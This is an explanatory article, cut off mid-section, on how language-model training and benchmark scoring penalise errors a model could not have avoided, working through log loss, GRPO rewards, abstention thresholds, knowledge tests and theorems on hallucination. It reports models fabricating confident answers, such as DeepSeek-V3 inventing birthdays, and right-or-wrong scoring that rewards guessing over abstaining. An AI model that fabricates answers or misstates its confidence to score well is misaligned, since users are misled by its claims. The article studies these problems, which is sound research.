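# Training penalties for errors a model could not have avoided

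## When is a model's error unavoidable, and how does training penalise it?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next and draws one. Training compares the model's output with a target text or grades it, then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities, so that the model would score better in the same situation. Many of the errors that training penalises are avoidable, such as slips in arithmetic. An error is unavoidable if no substantive answer available to the model would have prevented it, given the information the model had and the question it was asked.

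The word "substantive" excludes abstention. A model can nearly always reply "I don't know", and whether that reply is penalised depends on the scoring. The words "given what it knew" exclude lucky guesses, such as naming a random date that happens to be a stranger's birthday. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) speak of unavoidable errors more narrowly, meaning those that follow when a fact lacks repeated support in the training text, even if that text contains no mistakes. The worry is that penalising unavoidable errors may teach a model habits such as making up details, giving vague answers or misstating its confidence.

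### Four sources of unavoidable error

An unknown fact has a definite answer that the model never produces, however often it is sampled. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn. The model could have learned the date if it had appeared often enough in the training text.

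A chance outcome is a result that the information available at the time of answering does not determine, such as tomorrow's coin toss. No amount of text would help predict it, and the most a forecaster can offer is a probability. A chance outcome can later become a fact. Before the announcement of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, nobody outside the committee could do better than put odds on the winner. Afterwards, "Jon Fosse" was the right answer, though it was still an unknown fact for a model whose training text ended earlier.

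An impossible task, such as a sum with a number missing, has no right answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, made thousands of these by having an OpenAI model, o3-mini, spoil competition problems. It deleted a key condition, made one vague or contradictory, or removed the question. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers, starting with 1, are on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, the rest average 35 7/17, and the solver must name the erased number, which is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the erased number could also be 37, if the numbers run from 27 to 44, or 21, if they run from 18 to 52. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

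The same dataset provides a real example of wrong labels, which are incorrect training targets or answer keys. Two of its authors checked a sample by hand and judged 86.93 per cent of o3-mini's altered problems to be truly unanswerable. The answer key marks all of them as unanswerable and gives 0 for any substantive answer. Where an altered problem still had a solution, a model that found it received the same 0 as a model that invented one. The two reviewers had to settle disagreements first, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

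A trainer who sees only the grade cannot distinguish these cases from one another or from an ordinary mistake. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of false statements by models, tries to distinguish them by searching the pretraining text. It sorts the statements by whether the text contained the correct fact, a false claim (or a true one that misleads out of context), or neither. If the text contained the correct fact, the error may well have been avoidable. If it contained only a false claim, the model had in effect learned from a wrong label.

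### What a penalty is at each stage of training

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, divide training into three phases and point out that only the last presents wrong answers to a model as wrong. The earlier phases also penalise errors, but differently.

Pretraining comes first and uses a very large body of text. The model predicts each token from those before it, and the penalty is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was one half and 5.9 if it was 1/365. Each update raises the probability of the token in the text and lowers the total probability of the alternatives, since probabilities must add up to 1. The loss is above zero whenever the model gave the actual token a probability below 1, and it is calculated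 the same way whether the text is true, false or a record of coin tosses.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same log loss on different text. People or other models write pairs of prompts and good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss as the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the listed response y after the prompt x. The loss does not use any answer the model generates itself. If the prompt asks for an obscure birthday and the listed response is a date, training raises the probability of that date, whether or not the model has learned anything that supports it.

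In reinforcement learning, the model generates a response, a grader gives it a numerical score called the reward, and training changes the probabilities of the model's own responses to maximise the average reward. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how these probabilities change when a correct answer earns +1 and an incorrect one −1. A reward of +1 raises the probability of the tokens in the sampled answer and lowers that of all others. A reward of −1 lowers the probability of the sampled tokens and raises that of the alternatives, especially those that were already most probable.

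Suppose that a model is asked for a birthday it does not know, and that each possible reply is a single token. It gives 3 July a probability of 40 per cent, 15 June 30 per cent, 1 January 20 per cent and "I don't know" 10 per cent. It samples 3 July and receives a reward of −1. The update lowers the probability of 3 July and raises that of the other replies, with 15 June gaining the most, then 1 January, then "I don't know". The true date, to which the model gave almost no probability, gains almost none. The penalty provides evidence that 3 July was wrong, but no information about which reply would have been right.

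A reward of 0 can still penalise a wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward has only two values and counts abstaining as wrong. Some researchers set the lower value at −1 and others at 0, but the choice matters little in common methods such as GRPO. These methods compare each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question, and penalise answers that fall below it.

Jiang and colleagues also show that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which only the listed response is rewarded, with a reward of 1/π(y | x). The less likely the model was to give that response, the larger the implicit reward. If a model doesn't know a date and would produce the right one once in a thousand attempts, fine-tuning on that date weights it a thousandfold, whereas reinforcement learning can reward the date only when the model produces it.

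### How researchers decide that a fact is unknown

To study penalties for errors on unknown facts, researchers must first identify which facts are unknown to a given model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised a test for this called SliCK. They tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had only been pretrained, on questions built from the database Wikidata. They asked each question using ten different prompts, each beginning with four solved examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, made by choosing the most likely token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, whose tokens were chosen partly by chance. SliCK uses the resulting 170 answers to sort each question into one of four categories.

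| Category | Rule | Example, with the right answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
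| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The labels were fairly reliable. After fine-tuning on other questions, the models still answered at most 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly. But the grader accepted only exact matches with the listed answer. When Gekhman and colleagues read 100 rejected answers, they found that 6 paraphrased the listed answer and 4 were correct but more or less specific than it. Another weakness is that the Benedict question is nearly impossible to answer, because several American towns have that name.

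Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test in *TruthRL*: they draw 256 answers to each training question and call the question "out-of-knowledge" only if every answer is wrong. A model that gets a question right once in 200 attempts on average has a 72 per cent chance of giving at least one right answer in 256. But more attempts also produce more lucky guesses. A model that named dates at random would hit a given birthday at least once in 256 attempts about half the time, and the test would then count the birthday as known. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the more general point that, as the number of samples grows, "at least one right" comes to measure only whether the chance of success is above zero. A chance above zero is little evidence that anyone could rely on the model for the answer.

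A model may contain a fact even when it repeatedly answers wrongly. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models. On 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list by hand and scored every candidate with a simple classifier, which they had trained on other questions to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. In 9 per cent of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. Picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one, so this is weaker than knowledge in the everyday sense, but it is hard to explain if the fact is absent from the model.

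Larger models show a similar gap between storage and recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in the context of the original article, and as known only if it could answer four differently worded questions about the fact, two of them asked in the reverse direction. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without "thinking", meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly. Facts from Wikipedia are better documented than a private person's birthday,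 so models would surely store a smaller share of the obscure facts that matter most here.

An error that is unavoidable in a one-line reply may therefore be avoidable if the model can reason at length or the question is worded differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, test the effect of wording by rephrasing each question, and find that their labels settle after about ten paraphrases. They caution that further attempts can only move a question from inaccessible to accessible, so the measured share of inaccessible facts is an upper bound. The same caution applies to sampling tests. "Unknown" in these experiments describes what a model does under a particular test, and Gekhman and colleagues themselves call assessing a model's knowledge "an open problem".

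### Hedging, fabrication, calibration and the trouble with "hallucination"

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the statistician Philip Dawid's example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain. For a language model, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its share of correct answers. If a model claims 80 per cent confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration can be achieved with little knowledge. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and forecasts 30 per cent every day, is perfectly calibrated in the long run.

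Hedging means giving a vaguer or less confident answer than the model's knowledge warrants. For example, "sometime in autumn" is a hedge if the model has learned that the date is 30 September, but an honest answer if it has learned only the season. Researchers can measure hedging by finding questions that the model reliably answers correctly when pressed for specifics, then counting how often it answers them vaguely in normal use. When the model gives its confidence as a number, it is hedging if that number is lower than the share of its answers that are correct.

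Fabrication is stating a specific, plausible answer that the model has no basis for, such as the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. Researchers can measure it as the share of questions that get a specific answer when the model has no basis for one. They can use questions where a sampling test found that the model doesn't know the fact, or tasks that someone deliberately made impossible. Counting wrong answers would be a poor measure because a fabricated date is occasionally right, and a model that repeats a falsehood from its training text is wrong without having made anything up.

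Many studies report a rate of "hallucination" instead of any of these quantities. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that the word first described machine translations unrelated to the source text and later came to cover factual errors of all kinds. They ask what a technique that "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has reduced. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles and found only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should keep hallucination apart from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

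Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. In their 2024 study of fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues use it to mean a wrong answer, after fine-tuning, to a question the model could answer before. Their main experiments use a lower test score as the measure of this. They justify that choice by keeping the training and test facts separate, so that fine-tuning cannot teach the model test facts it lacked. A difference in score between two fine-tuned models must then come mostly from questions the original model could answer. This argument is sound for comparing models that always answer, but it does not show that the model made anything up. By their own account, a model that has forgotten an answer counts the same as one that still stores it but gets it wrong. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" would also lose marks on the test.

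## Which answer does each penalty favour when the truth cannot be known?

Suppose someone asks a model for a stranger's birthday, and nothing in its training text bears on the answer. Leaving aside 29 February, there are 365 possible dates, and the model has no basis for choosing among them. It can name one or say "I don't know". The better reply depends on the scoring and can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

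### Guessing, abstaining and the price of an error

Under a right-or-wrong reward that gives 1 point for the correct date and 0 for anything else, a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. The gain is tiny, but a wrong guess loses no points. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that always guesses can expect about 27 points more than one that always abstains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes about the answer, abstaining is never the best reply under a reward that gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to everything else, including "I don't know". The grader accepts at least one substantive reply, and the number of plausible replies is finite, so at least one of them has some chance of scoring 1. The same reasoning applies when a model uses a search engine and is still in doubt after searching.

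Suppose a wrong answer loses L points, a right answer earns 1, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, which is more than abstaining earns only if p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Cost of an error, L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for a blind birthday guess | Average score for an answer that is 60% likely to be right | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
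|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.003 | +0.60 | +0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.99 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 75% | −2.99 | −0.60 | +0.20 |
| 9 | 90% | −8.97 | −3.00 | −1.00 |

Abstaining is better than the blind guess if an error loses more than 1/364 of a point. A small penalty can also change which model scores higher. Kalai and colleagues' plain-language account of their work compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The older model scores higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. If each error lost a twentieth of a point, the newer model would score higher.

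Larger penalties matter when the model has partial knowledge. An answer that is 60 per cent likely to be right is worth giving if L is 1 but not if L is 3, so a model that doesn't know L cannot choose well in both cases. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that each question should include a confidence threshold t and that an error should lose t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule, solved for the penalty instead of the threshold. (Their preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but the formula gives 3.) Some examinations work similarly, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates know about the deduction in advance.

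Giving credit for abstaining can have the same effect as penalising errors. If a correct answer scores a, abstaining scores b and a wrong answer scores c, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (b − c)/(a − c). Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 therefore set a threshold of 50 per cent, as do scores of 1, 0 and −1.

If abstaining scores less than a wrong answer, the threshold is negative, and it is always best to give an answer, even one that is certain to be false. Kalai and colleagues suspect that this can happen on WildBench, a benchmark in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The rubric gives 5 or 6 points to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not meaningfully help the user, which might well include "I don't know". Even so, WildBench was the only one of the ten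 benchmarks they reviewed that gave any credit for abstaining. The other nine used right-or-wrong scoring.

Whether a scheme encourages hedging depends on what the grader accepts as correct. Suppose a question asks for a date. If only the exact date counts, "sometime in autumn" scores the same as a wrong date, even when the season is all the model has learned. If any true statement earns full marks, the vaguest reply is the safest. "On one of the 365 days of the year" would always score 1, so a model that had learned the exact date would score no higher by giving it.

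### A penalty on every reply changes nothing

If the grader takes a point off every possible reply, including the correct date and "I don't know", each reply's average score falls by one, so the same reply still has the highest average.

In GRPO, a deduction that is the same for every reply in a group has no effect. The method computes a reply's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's own reward and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that adding a constant to every reward does not change the advantages, because the average shifts by the same constant and the spread stays the same. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves this both for adding a constant and for multiplying every reward by a positive number.

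Suppose one reply in a group of eight to the birthday question happens to be right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the average reward is 0.125, the correct date has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong date has an advantage of −0.38. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average is −0.75, but the advantages are the same. Changing the reward for wrong answers from 0 to −1 therefore does not discourage errors any more strongly if abstaining is treated as wrong in both cases.

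When a model makes eight blind guesses at a date, all eight are wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Suppose instead that seven replies name wrong dates and one is "I don't know". Under a right-or-wrong reward, all eight still score 0 and the model still learns nothing. If errors lose 1 point and abstaining scores 0, the abstention has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong date −0.38, so training makes abstaining more likely, even though the model could not have avoided the errors by guessing better.

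In rare cases, one reply in a group guesses the correct date by luck. Under a right-or-wrong reward, the update then raises the probability of that date and lowers that of every other reply in the group, including any abstentions.

Simpler methods that do not subtract an average get the same result, but with more noise. Suppose a model answers 3 July with a probability of 40 per cent, and a grader gives −1 to every reply. When the model samples 3 July, the update pushes that date down with a force proportional to 0.6, and when it samples anything else, the update pushes 3 July up with a force proportional to 0.4. The downward push happens 40 per cent of the time and the upward push 60 per cent, so they cancel on average. In a short run they may not cancel exactly, and the probabilities can drift at random.

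This reasoning applies to the total reward. Many graders add up several rewards, for example one for correctness and one for style. Adding a constant to either is harmless, but doubling one changes their relative weight and, as *MO-GRPO* shows, can reverse which of two replies scores higher.

### Log loss and the unknown date

The penalty in pretraining is always the log loss, with no grader to choose another scoring scheme. If the text is equally likely to contain any of the 365 dates, the average loss is −(1/365) Σ ln q(d), where q(d) is the model's probability for date d and the sum runs over all dates.

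The average loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Moving some probability from one date to another would then raise the loss on the first date by more than it lowers the loss on the second, because the logarithm is steeper at lower values. With 1/365 on every date, the loss is ln 365, or about 5.90. If the model instead puts half its probability on 10 September and spreads the rest evenly, the average loss is 6.57, and with 99 per cent on that date it is 10.47.

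A model with no information about the date cannot get below 5.90 on average. That part of the loss is the same for every model, so it works like a uniform penalty and does not favour any particular behaviour. Only the excess above 5.90 does, and the model can eliminate it by being honest about its ignorance. This makes log loss a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. (The Brier score, which uses squared errors, is another.)

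When the model has to write a date instead of predicting one, sampling from the even distribution gives a wrong date 364 times in 365. Always choosing the most probable date is wrong just as often, because every date is equally probable. The model's probabilities are accurate, but the user sees "10 September" without its probability of 1/365.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference between prediction and generation with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. But when a model generates whole sentences of this kind, most of them will be false.

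Log loss also determines how often the model abstains. If the text always gives a date after "was born on", any probability the model puts on "I don't know" raises the average loss. Putting 10 per cent there raises it from 5.90 to 6.01. If one text in a hundred has "I don't know" there instead, the loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1 per cent. In either case the model learns how often writers said they didn't know the date, which has little to do with whether the model can give the right one.

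### Why generating a valid answer is harder than recognising one

The birthday is an extreme case because the model knows nothing about it. Kalai and colleagues derive a more general result for base models, which have only been through pretraining. They also have a related article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

The proof links writing to an easier task that Kalai and colleagues call "Is-It-Valid". Imagine a quiz made up of plausible statements. Half come from the training text, which by assumption contains only valid statements, and the other half are errors picked at random. For each statement, the quiz-taker must say whether it is valid. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every statement a probability. The model's answer counts as "valid" if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of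 possible errors, and as "error" otherwise. The theorem is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The other terms are easiest to understand from their values for a single unseen birthday, when the model gives each date a probability of 1/365.

| Term | Meaning | Value for one unseen birthday |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model generates an error | 364/365 |
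| err_iiv | Probability that the model gets a quiz question wrong | 1/2 |
| V | The valid statements | 1 statement, with the true date |
| E | The plausible errors | 364 statements, with the other dates |
| δ | Gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text | 0 |

The threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability falls just below it, so the model answers "error" each time. It is right about all the false dates and wrong about the true one, which makes up half of the quiz. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem implies that the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or about 0.99725. The actual rate is 0.99726.

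The proof of the theorem divides the statements at the threshold. Above it, the quiz mistakes are false statements that the model classifies as valid. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the quiz mistakes are valid statements that the model classifies as errors. Each valid statement's share of the quiz is half its probability in the text, so the total probability in the text of statements below the threshold is twice these mistakes' share of the quiz. The model gives those statements the same total probability, to within δ. At most |V|/|E| of it can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

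Kalai and colleagues extend the theorem to models that answer prompts. The ratio |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous replies to any prompt. If there are many possible errors and δ is small, a model that would fail the quiz must also make errors when it writes.

The reasoning also applies beyond missing facts. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of a request to decrypt a message without the key. The question has a definite answer, but if a calibrated model cannot tell the correct decryption from a random one, it will almost always be wrong when it tries to answer. Other errors come more from a poor model. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the single D. A better method could therefore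 avoid that error, unlike a wrong guess at the missing birthday.

### Facts that appear only once

Nobody can count the facts that a text leaves out, but the facts it mentions only once can be used to estimate how often a base model will face questions like the birthday. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose that a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If the sample grew, roughly a fifth of the next statements would concern people who had not yet appeared.

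Kalai and Vempala used this estimate in 2024 to show that a calibrated model must generate false statements at about the same rate, for facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues later derived a version from the quiz theorem and added prompts and abstention. If N is the number of training examples and sr is the share of them whose question has an answer only once in the training data, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

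err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, one should expect base models to fabricate at least 20 per cent of birthdays. The guaranteed minimum approaches 20 per cent only when the dataset is very large. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, the formula gives about 18 per cent. With one million, it gives about 8 per cent, because the √N term subtracts almost 12 percentage points.

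In the proof, the errors come from facts that the model has never seen. The facts it has seen once are used only to estimate how many unseen facts there are. The proof treats each unseen birthday as if someone had drawn it at random after training ended. This changes nothing, because training could not have used that birthday, and it makes clear that the model can do no better than chance.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that fabricates only slightly more often than the theorem's minimum. It memorises every fact in the data, including those that appear once. For unseen questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. The minimum for calibrated models in general therefore cannot be much higher than the theorem's.

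The minimum rate of fabrication varies with the type of fact. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about who ate what, and where, appear only once, in which case a calibrated model would fabricate about half of its statements of this kind. Books and articles usually appear in many reference lists, so pretraining does not force a model to invent titles. They suggest that limited model capacity may explain why models have invented them. The result does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules.

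### How far the assumptions hold

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each question has one correct answer that can be written in only one way, and that this answer is random and independent of the answers to other questions. They also assume that users ask about each topic as often as it appears in the training text. These assumptions are unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues argue that more realistic conditions would usually lead to more errors, since real text contains falsehoods and real users ask unusual questions. Kalai and Vempala are more cautious and allow that some complications, such as documents that contain several facts, might lower the minimum.

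Calibration is the theorem's most important assumption. The term has a special meaning here, because δ compares the model with the training text and does not involve any confidence the model states to a user. A model needs little knowledge to be calibrated in either this sense or the ordinary one. If it gave every possible statement the same probability, its δ would be zero.

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gives too much total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would reduce the log loss. A model flexible enough to make this adjustment should therefore have made it by the time training settles. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge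 that calibration over four options differs from calibration over all the statements a model might write, so this evidence is indirect.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship in models simple enough for them to measure every quantity. They used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the previous one. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each record appeared. As the share of records that appeared once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

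The increase is in the direction the theory predicts, but only half as steep as the 20 per cent example suggests. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because the models also became less calibrated as the share of single records rose. Counting the facts that appear once therefore will not predict how much a model fabricates unless one also measures its calibration.

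Miao and Kearns then made calibration worse on purpose. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a language model from Google, on invented biographies, and late in training repeated a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times. The rate of false statements fell by about 40 per cent, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. With ordinary training, accuracy kept improving slowly but the model fabricated more. They suggest that repetition shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well, so that it samples less often from those it is less sure of. In two versions of GPT-2, however, late repetition increased false statements, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8 to 10 per cent. These are small models by current standards, but the experiment supports the claim that calibration to the text and fabrication are connected.

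### A model can abstain

Kalai and Vempala say that readers should not take their paper's title to mean that fabrication is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and never fabricates because it says "I don't know" to everything else. In their plain-language account, they add that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, whereas one that has learned a little has to estimate how reliable its answer would be.

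The theorem does not require such a system to make errors, because its δ is large. Suppose that the training text admits ignorance about one birthday in a hundred, and that a model does so for every birthday it has not seen. On those questions, the model puts a probability of 1 on a reply that has a probability of 0.01 in the text, so δ is 0.99. The model imitates the text poorly, but its replies are not dishonest, and it loses no calibration in the ordinary sense. Pretraining rewards imitation, so a model needs further training, or a different design, to behave this way.

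Giving up calibration is not enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, consider any model that sometimes makes statements absent from its training text, whether or not it is calibrated. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare among all possible ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Whether the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements or concentrates it on a few, almost all of its new statements are likely to be false, because it has no way of picking out the few true ones. The only sure way to avoid this is to make no new statements, for example by repeating facts from the training text and otherwise using a stock phrase such as "I don't know".

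The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace it with a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If a model's statements from this frontier have an average probability γ of being true, it can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for every falsehood. The researchers trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and tested them on results newer than the models' training data. Training sets with more facts that appeared only once, which also leave more room for fabrication, led to more discoveries.

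With a penalty of L for each error, one of these conjectures is worth stating only if its probability of being true, p, exceeds L/(1 + L). This is the same as p/(1 − p) exceeding L, so the model must expect more than L true statements for each false one. When L is 3, a chemical formula is worth proposing if more than three such proposals would be right for each one that was wrong. A guess at a stranger's birthday would be right once for every 364 times it was wrong, so it is not worth stating.

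## Does fine-tuning on unknown facts teach a model to fabricate?

Fine-tuning data often contain facts the model has not learned. The people who write the example answers rarely know which facts the model has stored, and training pushes it towards their answers whether or not it knows the facts in them. Several researchers have argued that this teaches a model to make things up.

Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, traced the problem to behaviour cloning, or training a model to imitate demonstrations. If the demonstrator knows something the model doesn't, the model has to imitate a confident action without the information behind it. It should then give an action x the probability Σ P(x | h)P(h), where h is the missing information. Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to guessing h and then acting as if the guess were an observation. The mismatch can also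 go the other way, as when a model that is better at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates uses a calculator too often.

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a similar argument about facts in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder. He pictured a pretrained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that reads answers off the graph. Training on the answer "Sci-Fi" for the genre of Star Wars teaches the model to report what it has stored, provided the graph includes that fact. But if the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo is missing from the graph, training on "Solo" teaches the model to answer even when it hasn't stored the fact.

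Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added a distinction between memorising and generalising. Merely memorising a new answer is harmless, but trainers want the model to generalise to other questions, and a model that generalises from an answer it had no basis for learns to make answers up. Goldberg concluded that supervised fine-tuning is not enough for questions of fact, and that reinforcement learning should work better because made-up answers are usually wrong and would receive low scores.

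One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that in Schulman's account, fine-tuning leaves the stored facts unchanged, whereas ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters and might add the new fact, as pretraining does. Another pointed to OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which models fabricated less after supervised fine-tuning than before it. At that point nobody had tested the conjecture in a controlled experiment.

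### Learning unknown facts made a model worse on known ones

Gekhman and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2024 with PaLM 2-S, using the questions they had sorted with SliCK by how well the model knew the answers. Each fine-tuning set had 6,142 questions about 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces and record labels, and the share of unknown facts ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. They trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time it reproduced every training answer, and tested it on separate questions during training.

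The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when a model had learned most of the known facts in its training set but few of the unknown ones. At that stage, removing the unknown facts from the training set barely changed accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on both kinds of fact were clearly less accurate than models trained on the known facts alone, and the gap widened with the share of unknown facts.

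Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear regression, in which the shares are fractions of the whole training set:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

According to the regression, if half the training facts are unknown, learning the known half should raise accuracy by 3.65 percentage points and learning the unknown half should lower it by 4.15. In a run with this mixture, accuracy fell 4.2 points, from a peak of 43.0 per cent to 38.8 per cent after 50 epochs. Models learn unknown facts late, so the regression alone cannot separate the effect of those facts from that of long training. The comparison with filtered training sets can, since models trained only on known facts lost very little accuracy between the peak and the fiftieth epoch.

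Accuracy fell most when models trained on unknown facts alone, from a peak of 37.5 per cent to 25.8 per cent after 50 epochs. On questions that the original model had answered correctly with every prompt, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent. Models did best when they trained on known facts that the original model got right only sometimes. They scored 43.2 per cent after 50 epochs, compared with 40.0 per cent for models that trained on the most firmly known facts.

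The harm also spread to seven kinds of fact absent from the training data, with smaller coefficients of +3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning unknown locations could make the model worse at naming the founders of organisations. Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the conjecture. They thought the model had probably learned a general behaviour of giving answers that its knowledge did not support.

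That reading is plausible, but training could also have lowered the test score by damaging the stored facts or the model's access to them. Finding out whether a model has learned to fabricate requires testing it on questions it could not have answered in the first place.

### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did look at such questions. They call a question unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on it when given a few solved examples, and they treat familiarity as a matter of degree. They hypothesize that, because unfamiliar examples are hard to learn one by one, a model can instead reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like.

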